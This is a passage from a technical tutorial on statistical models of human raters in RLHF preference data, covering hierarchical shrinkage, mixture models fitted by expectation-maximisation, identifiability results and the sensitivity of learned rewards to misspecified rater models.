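A developer who knew every rater's reward gap would still have to decide how to combine the gaps. In the grant example, adding them up favours mentioning the grant, while a majority vote favours leaving it out.

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the right way to combine ratings depends on why the designer is asking for them. Raters may be there to extend the designer's judgement to cases the designer has no time to consider. Their disagreements are then noise around one target, and the designer can overrule them. OpenAI's researchers described their work on InstructGPT, an early chatbot model, in these terms, and counted it against prospective raters if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. On this view, a designer who wants students to hear about financial aid can treat the 70% as mistaken.

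Ratings may also serve as evidence. If the question is factual, such as whether an answer describes the grant's rules correctly, the developer should look for raters who know the subject, and a majority vote may be good enough. If the question is what the community thinks, the finding is the percentage of raters who chose each answer, and reporting only the most popular answer discards it. In that case, low agreement between raters doesn't mean the data is bad.

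Finally, raters may have the authority to decide, like a small legislature. Coyne thinks they could gain it only if they are a random or representative group and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Majority rule is then a natural starting point, but choosing it over a rule that protects minorities requires further moral argument.

These roles call for incompatible procedures. Screening out raters who disagree with the designer makes sense if raters are meant to extend the designer's judgement, but it defeats the purpose if they are meant to represent the public. Coyne recommends splitting the task into dimensions and choosing a role for each. A developer might ask specialists about accuracy and a representative sample about tone. The developer has to choose these roles before modelling the ratings, because a better fit can't show whether a minority's strong preference should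 outweigh a majority's weak one.

### Steadying each rater's estimate

Fitting a separate model to each rater preserves the differences in their preferences but leaves few answers for estimating each parameter. *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits* (Estes and Maddox, 2005) compares the risks of relying on individual fits with those of relying on averages.

The position term shows how large the problem can be. If some raters favour the left answer and others the right, each rater needs a separate term. Suppose a rater judges 40 pairs of about equally good answers. Each comparison adds roughly 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the information about the term, for a total of 10, so the sampling variance is about 1/10 = 0.10 and the typical error is about 0.32. Even if no rater had a position habit, about 5 in 100 would get an estimate beyond ±0.62, which corresponds to choosing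 one side at least 65% of the time.

A hierarchical model corrects for this by pulling each estimate towards the population mean, which statisticians call shrinkage. If the raters' true position terms follow a bell curve, the formula is:

adjusted estimate = population mean + w × (raw estimate − population mean)

w = population variance / (population variance + sampling variance)

Suppose the position terms have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, so their variance is 0.09. With 40 comparisons, w is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.10) = 0.47. A rater whose raw estimate is 0.8, which corresponds to choosing the left-hand answer 69% of the time, gets an adjusted estimate of 0.38, which corresponds to 59%. With 400 comparisons, w would be 0.90 and the adjusted estimate would be 0.72.

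The analyst can estimate the population variance from the data by subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of the raw estimates. In this example, the raw estimates would have a variance of about 0.19, and subtracting the sampling variance of 0.10 leaves 0.09. Without the subtraction, the analyst would overestimate the standard deviation between raters as 0.44 instead of 0.30. In practice, software usually estimates the population and individual parameters together.

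The next table gives the typical error in a rater's position term under each approach, assuming the analyst knows the population mean and variance.

| Comparisons per rater | One term for everyone | Separate terms | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 400 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Ignoring the differences between raters works much better than fitting each rater separately when there are 10 comparisons per rater, but much worse when there are 400. The hierarchical model does best throughout, though with 10 or 400 comparisons per rater it is only slightly better than the better of the other two methods.

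The hierarchical model does better on average across raters, but it can do worse for unusual ones. If a rater's true position term is 2, the adjusted estimate from 40 comparisons would typically be below 1, so the developer would correct for less than half of the habit. A distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve pulls such raters' estimates less toward the average.

The model can also assume the wrong distribution of preferences among raters. In the grant example, a bell curve would have a mean of +0.8 and a standard deviation of 2.7. The model would pull its estimates for raters with few answers towards a mild liking for the grant answer, which no rater has. A mixture model suits such a population better.

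Shrinkage also distorts comparisons between groups. If the true position terms of two groups differ by 0.2 and each rater makes 40 comparisons, pulling every rater towards one shared mean roughly halves the estimated difference. The analyst should instead let the groups have different means within the model. Even then, there may be too little data to detect the difference. With 25 raters in each group, an ordinary test on the raw estimates would detect it only a little over a third of the time. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* recommends checking this beforehand by simulating both groups and counting how often the test succeeds.

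### What rater-specific parameters are worth

Personal parameters should be included only if they predict choices better than a pooled model does. A rater who has given no answers has no personal estimates, so a fair test holds out whole raters, reveals perhaps the first ten answers from each, updates that person's parameters and scores predictions of the remaining answers. The pooled model should be scored on the same remaining answers. In the grant example, personal parameters could reduce log loss from 0.69 to 0.42 at most, and that would require knowing each rater's group.

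In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) asked about 450 people to judge moral dilemmas and about 450 others to choose between films. They fitted a separate preference model to each person from only 20 choices. Because a text has thousands of measurable features, they had a language model propose ten that seemed relevant, such as privacy or emotional depth, and estimated only how much each person cared about those.

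Among the roughly 150 people in each study who gave only choices as feedback, these models predicted held-out choices more accurately than personal models built on ten random combinations of features. The gain was 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Both sets of models were personal, so the comparison doesn't measure the gain over a pooled model. It does suggest that the choice of what to estimate matters a great deal when each rater gives only 20 answers.

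Wojtowicz and colleagues also let other participants correct the model's guesses about their preferences, and shrank each person's estimates towards a profile built from these corrections. For the dilemmas, the amount of shrinkage they had set before the experiment was too high. Cross-validation nearly always favoured less shrinkage, and with less, the corrections raised accuracy by a further 2.3 to 4.5 points, depending on how people gave them. A developer should likewise use held-out choices to set the amount of shrinkage.

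### How common each model is among raters

Raters may differ in the formula they follow as well as in its parameters. In Knox and colleagues' delivery task, regret fit the data better than partial return by about 85 units of log-likelihood, summed over 50 raters. We can't tell from this total how many of the 50 judged by regret.

A few raters can decide such a sum. Suppose that the data from 45 of 50 raters favour regret by 1 unit each, and the data from the other 5 favour partial return by 12 units each. Partial return then leads by 60 to 45. If one model must apply to everyone, that 15-unit lead means odds of more than 3 million to 1 in favour of partial return, even though regret fits 90% of the raters better.

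Random-effects model selection drops the assumption that one model applies to everyone and estimates how common each model is. A simple version works as follows:

1. Start by assuming that the models are equally common.
2. For each rater, calculate the probability that each model produced that person's answers, given how well the models fit and how common they are.
3. Average these probabilities over raters to get new estimates of how common the models are.
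4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In the example, a lead of 1 unit means odds of 2.7 to 1, so each of the 45 raters starts with a 73% probability of judging by regret, while each of the other 5 has a probability of almost zero. Regret's estimated share is 66% after the first round and settles at 84%. *Formal Comparison of Dual-Parameter Temporal Discounting Models in Controls and Pathological Gamblers* explains that an outlier's influence is limited here because no probability can exceed 1. A rater who favoured partial return by 1,000 units would have no more influence than one who favoured it by 12.

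The full Bayesian method, described in the software paper *VBA*, also puts a prior on the shares and computes each model's exceedance probability, the probability that it is more common than any other candidate. This is easy to mistake for the share of raters who follow the model. If 550 of 1,000 raters clearly follow one model and 450 the other, the first has an exceedance probability of about 99.9%, yet it is wrong for 45% of raters. A developer should report both the exceedance probability and the share.

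Analysts often base these scores on BIC, which penalizes models for their flexibility. Half the difference between two models' BIC values approximates the difference in their log evidence. *dynConfiR*, a package for models of decision confidence, does this conversion for each person and runs the group analysis. If the candidates include a model that responds at random, its estimated share indicates how many people clicked without engaging with the task.

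Researchers disagree about how many raters the method needs. According to *Optimistic and pessimistic assumptions in Piray's power analysis for computational model selection*, Piray recently argued that many studies have too few participants for random-effects selection, and that assuming one model for everyone can produce extremely high rates of false positives. The commentary responds that Piray's simulations differ from realistic conditions, making some estimates too pessimistic and others too optimistic. The warning about assuming one model for everyone seems sound in principle, as the 50 raters show. To choose a sample size without relying on either side's assumptions, a developer can simulate the planned study with a known mix of raters.

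The method also forces each rater into one category. That works better for distinguishing regret from partial return than for deciding whether a rater has a position habit, since most people probably have a slight one. A hierarchical model with a position term for each rater is more informative for habits that vary by degree.

### Differences in β and differences in values

Even with separate parameters for each rater, choices alone can't separate how much a rater cares from how consistently they answer, because choices determine only β times the reward gap, as noted earlier. The 30% who favoured the grant answer had log-odds of 5, which could mean a gap of 5 with β = 1, or a gap of 1 with β = 5. In the second case, these raters care no more than the others do but answer more consistently. The average gap is then 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4, so the average now favours leaving the grant out.

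Any sum or average of rewards across people depends on an assumption about their scales. Setting β to 1 for everyone treats more consistent raters as if they care more. Rescaling each rater's rewards to the same spread treats everyone as caring equally, even someone nearly indifferent between the answers. A developer can report the result under both assumptions and see whether the preferred output changes.

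Ratios of weights within each rater are safer to compare across raters than the weights themselves. Suppose accuracy raises one rater's log-odds of choosing an answer by 2 and brevity raises them by 1, while for another rater the increases are 1 and 0.5. Both give accuracy twice the weight of brevity, and the second rater's smaller increases may only reflect tiredness. A third rater whose increases are 1 for accuracy and 2 for brevity weighs the two qualities differently, and a change in β could not produce that difference.

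Even a real difference in weights may only reflect different readings of the instructions. Coyne points out that a rater told to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. The data then become a mixture of answers to different questions, which Coyne calls fragmentation.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset in which raters had been asked to choose the more helpful response in one half and the less harmful response in the other. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained on the harmlessness half preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 25.1% for one trained on both halves.

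Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. In one version, the response itself explained 63% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 53% for the harmlessness data, but only 41% for the two combined. Scoring each response by the low end of its range cut the rate of harmful preferences to 13.4%. Accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model trained on the same data.

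The method needs no rater identifiers, so it can be used on existing datasets, but without them a wide range is hard to interpret. It could come from two criteria, from people with opposing values, or from individuals who waver. Giving disputed responses low scores is a sensible precaution when the dispute is about harm, but in the grant example it could penalize the answer that some students badly need.

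## Grouping raters into types with mixture models

For raters who form distinct groups, as in the grant example, a mixture model replaces the hierarchical model's bell curve with a small number of types, each with its own reward function. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give the formula, which for two types is:

P(A over B) = w₁ × logistic(r₁(A) − r₁(B)) + w₂ × logistic(r₂(A) − r₂(B))

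Here w₁ and w₂ are the types' shares of the population, and r₁ and r₂ are their rewards. In the grant example, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, and the reward gaps are −1 and +5, which gives the 48.6% found earlier.

### Fitting by expectation-maximisation

If the developer knew each rater's type, they could fit a Bradley-Terry model to each type separately. If they knew each type's rewards, they could work out who probably belongs to which. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between these two problems:

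1. Choose starting rewards and a starting share for each type.
2. For each rater and type, multiply the type's share by the probability it gives to every answer from that rater. Divide by the total over types to get the rater's probability of belonging to each.
3. Refit each type's rewards to all the ratings, weighting each rating by the probability that its rater belongs to the type. Set each share to the average of these probabilities over raters.
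4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the log loss stops falling.

Suppose 1,000 raters each judge three pairs of summaries, and one summary in each pair is fuller. Half the raters want completeness and choose the fuller summary 90% of the time. The other half want brevity and choose it 10% of the time. On average, 365 raters will choose the fuller summary three times, 135 twice, 135 once and 365 never.

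The developer sees only these counts. They start by guessing that there are two equally common types, which choose the fuller summary 60% and 40% of the time. A rater who chose it three times then has a 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 77% chance of belonging to the 60% type. Refitting the types with these probabilities changes their rates to 71% and 29%. The next three rounds give 84%, 89% and 90% for the completeness type, and 16%, 11% and 10% for the brevity type.

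The result depends on the starting guess. If both types start at 50%, every rater is equally likely to belong to each, so refitting returns 50% for both and the estimates never change. If the types start at 40% and 60%, the algorithm finds the right types with their labels swapped, which is harmless.

Assigning each rater entirely to the more likely type would distort the estimated sizes of the types. In the grant example, a rater whose only answer favoured the grant has a 61% chance of belonging to the minority. Putting every such rater in the minority would raise its estimated share from 30% to 49%. EM avoids this by counting 39% of each such rater towards the majority.

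### What the type belongs to

Step 2 multiplies the probabilities of a rater's answers because it assumes each rater keeps one type throughout. Other mixtures draw a new type for every answer. The lapse rate described earlier works this way, since the same person guesses on some answers and judges on others. The shares of the types can also depend on the prompt, as they would if people rewarded accuracy in medical answers and wit in jokes.

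The developer may need to build separate systems if the groups are lasting types of rater, but should build one system that treats different requests differently if they are types of prompt.

Rater identifiers make it possible to tell which kind is present. In the summary example, half of all answers favour the fuller summary on each pair, as they would if everyone tossed a coin. But a randomly chosen rater picks the fuller summary on both of two pairs (0.9² + 0.1²) / 2 = 41% of the time, compared with 25% if everyone tossed coins or if a new type were drawn for each answer. This check doesn't require any rater to see the same pair twice, but the pairs must involve the same difference in values.

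Two answers per rater are enough to show that raters differ, but not to identify the types. The same 41% would arise if half the raters always chose the fuller summary on the first pair and chose it 82% of the time on the second, while the other half never chose it on the first pair and chose it 18% of the time on the second. The rates of the other answer combinations would also be the same. A third answer from each rater rules out this alternative.

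Pooled comparisons can't reveal the average reward, but *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that even minimal information about raters substantially improves training.

### What anonymous comparisons can identify

Theorems about mixtures of Bradley-Terry models seem to contradict each other. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, prove that anonymous paired comparisons can't always identify two types of rater, even if other raters name their favourite among all the outputs. A simple example uses only paired comparisons. Suppose both types find every output except A equally good. Comparisons without A then split evenly, and A wins the same percentage against every other output, say 70%. Two types of equal size would produce this result if they chose A 90% and 50% of the time, or if they chose it 80% and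 60% of the time. Adding more outputs of the same quality as A's competitors doesn't help tell these two cases apart.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that such cases are exceptional. If raters compare at least five outputs in every possible pairing, the percentages determine both types' rewards and shares for almost every population of two types. "Almost every" means that rewards and shares drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being an exception. This is called generic identifiability, while strict identifiability allows no exceptions.

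Four outputs are too few because they give only six percentages for seven unknowns: three reward gaps for each type and one share. Five outputs give ten percentages for nine unknowns. Having more percentages than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry and computer algebra.

Anonymous percentages carry this information because mixing types stops the log-odds from adding up around loops, as with the pooled Arena voters. The discrepancy can be small, though. If half the raters see gaps of 1 between A and B and between B and C, and the other half see no gaps, 69% prefer A to C, while a single reward function would predict 72%. Detecting this difference reliably would take more than 2,600 ratings of each pair, and estimating the types from it would take even more.

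The exceptions are also more realistic than "zero probability" suggests, because some raters do guess. Suppose 20% of raters share a reward function and the other 80% guess. Their pooled choices match those of a population in which 60% have that reward function and 40% have its exact opposite. If raters with the original reward function choose A 88% of the time, both populations choose it about 58% of the time.

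*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) uses a similar case to prove that one paired comparison per rater can't identify raters' preferences. In its model, a reward is a weighted sum of an output's features. If half the raters have one set of weights and the other half have the opposite weights, every comparison splits 50-50, however strong the preferences are.

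They then apply a theorem from econometrics to show that one choice among three outputs per rater is enough. Suppose half the raters give a long answer a reward of 2, a medium one 0 and a short one −2, and the other half reverse this. Each pairwise comparison then splits evenly, just as it would if raters chose at random. But when raters choose among all three answers, only 12% pick the medium one, because it is nobody's favourite, compared with a third under random choice. The theorem requires outputs with sufficiently varied features, shown to raters independently of their preferences. It also assumes that each rater's choices follow the extended Bradley-Terry formula, so a habit of picking the middle option as a safe compromise would hide some of the split.

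These results are compatible because one counterexample disproves strict identifiability, while generic identifiability allows exceptions, including the opposite camps. Chidambaram and colleagues also allow any distribution of preferences, not just two types, which leaves more explanations to rule out.

| Data | Population | Identifiable? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous paired comparisons | Two types, with no exceptions allowed | No | Zhao and Xia |
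| Anonymous comparisons of every pair among five or more outputs | Two types, with rare exceptions | Yes | Zhang and colleagues |
| One paired comparison per rater | Any distribution of feature weights | No | Chidambaram and colleagues |
| One choice among three outputs per rater | Any distribution of feature weights, under the conditions above | Yes | Chidambaram and colleagues |
| Many varied paired comparisons per rater | Each rater's own feature weights | Yes | Chidambaram and colleagues |

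The last row weakens the argument that developers need choices among three options. Paired comparisons can work if the dataset records who answered and each person answers enough varied questions. Chidambaram and colleagues object that a realistic reward has so many features that each person would have to give an enormous number of answers. That is true for recovering each rater's full reward function, but finding a few types needs fewer answers from each person because answers from raters of the same type can be pooled.

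Identifying more types requires more outputs, even when raters rank all of them. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that complete rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer outputs can't always identify k types, so three types need at least six outputs.

### How much three-way choices help

Chidambaram and colleagues tested their theory on three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated rater answered one question. The researchers used a version of EM that trains a separate language model for each type, and scored each personality with whichever model suited it best.

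| Training method | Accuracy for the two opposites | Accuracy for the other personality |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53% and 51% | 67% |
| EM with paired choices | 52% and 55% | 65% |
| EM with three-way choices | 58% and 58% | 63% |
| Separate models using true types | 76% and 77% | 71% |

Three-way choices helped with the opposites, as the theory predicts, but most of the possible gain remained out of reach.

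In another test, simulated raters from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan each answered 32 paired questions based on real opinion polls. EM averaged 73.5% accuracy over the four countries, against 73.0% for a single model. Training on the raters' true countries reached only 74.0%, so grouping raters into types could add little. EM produced larger reward gaps between preferred and rejected answers, but larger gaps can reflect a change of scale and don't imply better predictions.

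### Types that depend on the prompt

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lets the shares vary with the prompt. It adds several small "heads" to an existing reward model, each producing its own reward. A separate network, the router, sets each head's share based on the prompt.

The hidden types in this study were criteria rather than people. The researchers used two datasets, HelpSteer2 and RPR, with judgments of responses on criteria such as correctness, verbosity and humour. For each criterion, they marked the higher-scoring response in a pair as preferred. They then mixed all the pairs together without labelling them by criterion.

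The heads specialised. On RPR, one of ten heads chose correctly on every test pair about clarity but on only 33% of those about creativity. Another scored 28% on clarity and 90% on creativity. Taking the best head for each criterion gave an average accuracy of 92%, compared with 66% for a single reward. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 81% and 76%. But the researchers picked the best heads using the test answers, so these averages show that suitable heads existed but not that the system could have found them.

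For a more realistic test, they gave the router a description of the relevant criterion and trained it on 50 labelled examples per criterion. MiCRo's accuracy was then 82% on RPR and 78% on HelpSteer2, while the single reward, which had no such examples, stayed at 66% and 76%. MiCRo's advantage on RPR shrank to one point, 81% against 80%, when both systems learned instead from a general collection of about 700,000 comparisons.

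Shen and colleagues also prove that a single Bradley-Terry model has an unavoidable error when the population is a mixture of rater types. Their proof doesn't restrict how the prediction is made, so the same bound applies to a mixture model used without information about which type of rater gave the answer. Reducing the error requires information about the type, which here comes from the description of the criterion.

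Their tests also show why accuracy is a poor guide to the number of types. Too few heads lowered accuracy, but extra heads did little harm because the router gave redundant ones small shares. On HelpSteer2, three of the five heads did best on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and the other two on complexity and verbosity, which looks more like two types than five. The researchers suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated on held-out data.

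### Attentive and casual users

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, use a mixture to find careless raters among a chatbot's ordinary users, who occasionally see two responses and pick one. The responses come from two different language models, A and B. An attentive user should prefer the stronger model's responses more often, while a careless one clicks at random. Their formula is:

P(user chooses A's response) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

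Here μ is how often a fully attentive user prefers model A, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. The simplest version has two types of user, casual and attentive, each with its own η.

A user's choices determine only the product η × (μ − 1/2). If a user chooses A 60% of the time, μ could be 0.6 with η = 1, or 1 with η = 0.2. Cai and Li therefore assume in their main analysis that μ is known and the same for everybody, and suggest estimating it from a few tens of expert judgements. That may be too few. With 50 judgements and a true μ of 0.74, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 0.62 to 0.86. The estimated η for a user who chooses A 62% of the time would then range from 1 down to 0.33.

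The fitting works well when it is given the right μ. In one simulation, 60% of users had an η of 0.4 and 40% had an η of 0.98, and EM reached the true values from every starting point shown. The researchers also prove that, under these assumptions, the algorithm converges to the true values as the number of users and answers grows.

Next they simulated 400 users with 50 answers each, kept the 80% who seemed most attentive, and trained a language model on those users' choices. The table shows how often the trained model's responses beat the original model's on one set of prompts, for three pairs of response-writing models.

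| μ | All users | Filtered by estimated attentiveness | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the two models are equally good, attentive and casual users both choose A half the time, so filtering does nothing.

In these simulations, a single reward model generated every attentive choice, so all attentive users had the same values, unlike real users. If most people prefer model A but someone sincerely likes the two models equally, that person gets an η of zero and the filter discards their ratings. Cai and Li suggest clustering users or taking prompts into account when μ differs between people. Asking users the same question more than once would help more, since a sincere user should repeat their answer more often than someone clicking at random, but the researchers note that platforms can't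 require users to repeat their judgements.

### How false types arise

EM returns as many types as the developer specifies, whether or not they exist. It can produce convincing types even when preferences vary smoothly. Suppose raters' log-odds of choosing the fuller summary follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, so most raters are near the middle and there are no distinct types. If each rater judges three similar pairs, a mixture of two equally sized types, one choosing the fuller summary 81% of the time and the other 19%, exactly reproduces the frequency of every combination of answers, so recruiting more raters would never reveal the mistake.

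A fourth answer per rater can distinguish the two-type model from the bell curve. The two-type model predicts that 42% of raters will split their answers three to one, while the bell curve predicts 37%, and a developer could detect that difference with several hundred raters. But if the developer then added a third type, the model would again fit perfectly, even with five answers per rater. The number of types that seems necessary can therefore keep growing with the amount of data.

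Cai and Li fitted two types to a continuous distribution of attentiveness and correctly found a casual cluster and an attentive one, but the distribution they chose had two peaks, so there were clusters to find. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a continuum, and defend types as a standard, interpretable approximation. This approximation is reasonable if the developer wants to build a few systems for a varied public, but it doesn't justify describing the types as real groups of people.

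A mixture model with the wrong choice rule can also produce false types. In Xing's three-output example, every rater has the same rewards, but because of inattention only 60% choose A, the best output, over B or over C. A mixture fits the percentages almost perfectly with two types, 60% of raters who love A and 40% who hate it, and both types give B a reward 2 higher than C's. The developer might then build a separate system for a minority that doesn't exist.

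Researchers could detect this error if the data included rater identifiers. If the camps were real, 60% of raters would choose A over both B and C, compared with 36% if raters shared the same rewards and made each choice independently.

A mixture model can find false types even when the data include rater identifiers. If some raters tend to pick the first response and others the second, they can look like two groups that disagree about quality, unless the developer randomises the order separately for each rater. Differences in β can also look like types, but then one type's reward gaps will all be roughly the same multiple of the other's.

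### Tests for a mixture

Model recovery for a mixture model should test whether the analysis recovers the number of types and their sizes from simulated populations with one, two and three types. Some simulated datasets should also come from a hierarchical model with no types. If the analysis often finds two types in those datasets, then finding two in the real ratings is weak evidence that the raters fall into two types.

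The same simulations can show whether BIC chooses the number of types well. With 20 outputs and 10,000 ratings, each further type adds 19 reward gaps and a share of the raters, so under BIC it must raise the log-likelihood by about 92. But BIC's usual justification fails when the extra type is unnecessary, because a type with no members can have any rewards without changing the fit. The simulations show how much an unnecessary type typically raises the log-likelihood.

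Chidambaram and colleagues warn that EM is sensitive to where it starts, so the random starts described earlier matter here too. The developer should keep the best solution, but also match up the type labels across the best few solutions and compare them. If solutions with nearly the same log loss put many raters in different types, the data don't determine the grouping.

A mixture should also pass the test on held-out raters described earlier. In the summary example, the mixture can predict a new rater's first answer no better than a coin flip, for a log loss of 0.69. After seeing one answer, it can update the rater's type probabilities, and its expected loss on the next answer falls to 0.47. After two answers the expected loss falls to 0.41, and if the type were known it would be 0.33. A pooled model's expected loss stays at 0.69 however many of the rater's answers it sees.

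If a mixture model predicts held-out raters better than a pooled model does, this shows only that raters differ. To support the claim that raters form types, the mixture must also beat a hierarchical model on the same held-out raters. Each of these raters should have given well over three answers.

High membership probabilities are not evidence that raters fall into types. Suppose a rater from the bell-curve population chooses the fuller summary in 55 of 100 comparisons. Neither type in the two-type model fits this rater well, but the model assigns the rater to the 81% type with near certainty because the 19% type fits even worse.

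Plotting how often each rater chose the fuller summary is more informative. In the bell-curve population, 16% of raters have a true rate between 40% and 60%, while the two-type model places no raters in that range. With 100 answers per rater, that difference would be easy to see.

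## Deciding whether the learned reward can be trusted

No rater model is exactly right, so the important questions for training are how much of the model's error reaches the reward and whether that error changes the AI system's behavior.

### How far a small error carries

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this question for rewards inferred from demonstrations, in which a person performs a task instead of judging outputs. They measured a model's error by its divergence from real behaviour, which is its extra log loss compared with a perfect model when both use the true reward. If raters choose A 77% of the time and the model predicts 73% from the true reward, the divergence is about 0.004.

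Their first theorem shows that, for any dataset and any assumed model of someone choosing from a continuous range of actions, there can be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the unknown reward favours either low or high numbers. The person follows the model, except that someone who strongly favours low numbers is also far more likely than the model predicts to pick from a tiny interval next to 1. If we see a pick of 1, the model implies that the person favours high numbers, when they actually favour low ones. The interval can be so small that the divergence between the person's behaviour and the model is negligible.

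Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to sit exactly where the data happen to fall. Their second theorem excludes such cases by assuming strong log-concavity, and gives a limit:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The constant c measures how sharply the log loss rises as the reward moves away from the best fit. With unlimited data, the true reward's loss can exceed the lowest loss by at most the divergence. Strong log-concavity means that a reward at distance d from the best fit has a loss at least c/2 × d² above the lowest. So if d is the true reward's distance from the best fit, c/2 × d² can't exceed the divergence.

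Log-concavity roughly requires that once a choice becomes less likely as a reward rises, it doesn't become more likely again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues found a simple grid task that violates this condition. Moving up is the best action if the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between, so seeing someone move up supports two separate ranges. A lapse rate also violates the condition, because once any answer could be a guess, the loss is almost the same for a bad reward as for a terrible one.

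The plain Bradley-Terry model meets the condition for a single reward gap if the gap is bounded. There, c is the smallest value of q × (1 − q), where q is the predicted probability of choosing A. It is 0.045 if the log-odds stay between −3 and 3, but only 0.00012 if they can reach 9. These two cases show the difference:

| What the model leaves out | True gap | Divergence | Gap returned | Largest error the theorem allows |
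|---|---|---|---|---|
| A habit that adds 0.2 to the log-odds | 1 | 0.0037 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Guessing on 1 question in 500 | 9 | 0.0015 | 6.8 | 4.9 |

The second model is closer to real behaviour but gives a reward error eleven times as large. When raters are almost unanimous, a few slips greatly change the estimated gap. This matters only if the system needs the sizes of the gaps as well as the order.

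The theorem also assumes that exactly one reward fits best, so it does not address non-identification. If changing the reward in some direction does not affect how well it fits the data, c is zero and the theorem gives no limit. The theorem does not account for sampling error either, because it defines the true reward as the one that best fits the collected data under the true model.

### What the experiments add

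Hong and colleagues simulated people navigating a grid who underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. In a spacecraft-landing game, the simulated players misjudged the physics or were still learning. Reward error grew gradually with divergence in all the tests, with no sign of the sudden failures in the first theorem.

Ten people then played the landing game, and often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate their pooled play and treated it as the true model of a human player. They then started with a model of a near-optimal player and moved it step by step towards this network. As the model got closer, the estimate of where the players were trying to land improved.

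This evidence is encouraging but limited. Each step moved the model straight towards the right answer, whereas a developer revising a rater model may fix one mistake and introduce another. The reward also had only one unknown number, the position of the landing pad.

Skalse and Abate argue that the distance between two sets of reward values is a poor measure of harm. If the true rewards are 1.0 for output A and 0.9 for output B, estimates of 0.9 and 1.0 are each off by only 0.1 but favour the wrong output. Estimates of 10 and 9 are much further off but still favour the right one. Skalse and Abate instead use distances that put an upper bound on how much true reward is lost by optimising the wrong function. By that measure, even mild mistakes about how much people discount the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, can cause very large errors in the learned reward.

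Hong and colleagues' own limits for these two mistakes grow linearly with the size of the error, but the multipliers are huge. In their grid tasks, with five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount of 2% per step, the multiplier for mistaken beliefs about outcomes is 75,000. An error of 0.01 in those beliefs gives a limit of 750 on the divergence, which is too high to rule out anything of interest.

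*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies learning rewards from preferences when the analyst's beliefs about hidden parts of the situation are slightly wrong. With the recommended settings, the resulting bias shrinks roughly with the square root of the belief error, so halving the bias requires cutting the belief error to a quarter.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case in which a misspecified Bradley-Terry model reverses the direction of raters' average preference. The case has two responses of one kind and two of another, so four pairs contain one of each. Raters prefer the first kind 98% of the time in one of these pairs but lean towards the second kind in the other three. The average log-odds favour the first kind, yet the fitted model gives the second kind the higher average reward. A developer who wants to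 know whether training will encourage a trait should therefore examine the fitted reward as well as the ratings.

### The wrong kind of mistake

A rater model can also be wrong about the kind of mistake people make. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. They inferred each person's reward twice, once with the correct model of the bias and once with a Boltzmann-rational model, in which better actions are more likely and β sets how much more. With two options, the Boltzmann-rational model is the Bradley-Terry model.

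Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more damage than the biases themselves. In some cases it was worse than ignoring the behaviour altogether, which gives a log loss of 4.16 when there are 64 equally likely rewards. A wrong model can have a higher loss by assigning high probability to the wrong reward.

Their example is a short-sighted person on a grid with one reward nearby and another further away. The person plans at most four steps ahead, so they walk to the nearby reward without considering the distant one. The Boltzmann model assumes that they considered both, so under that model their choice implies that the distant reward can't be much better. Raters who judge a long report by its first page would cause the same error in a Bradley-Terry model, which would treat everything on the later pages as unimportant.

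A bias that the analyst knows about can make the reward easier to infer. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all of them, so their behavior revealed almost nothing about which reward they had (a log loss of 1.383, against 1.386 for a pure guess). Drivers who planned three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the log loss fell to 0.690.

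Chan and colleagues also found that an approximate model was often good enough. Models that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often beat the Boltzmann model, as did models that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness. A developer will probably gain more from finding out what raters overlook than from estimating β more precisely. However, the study used simulated people in small worlds, and the analyst was told which kind of bias to model.

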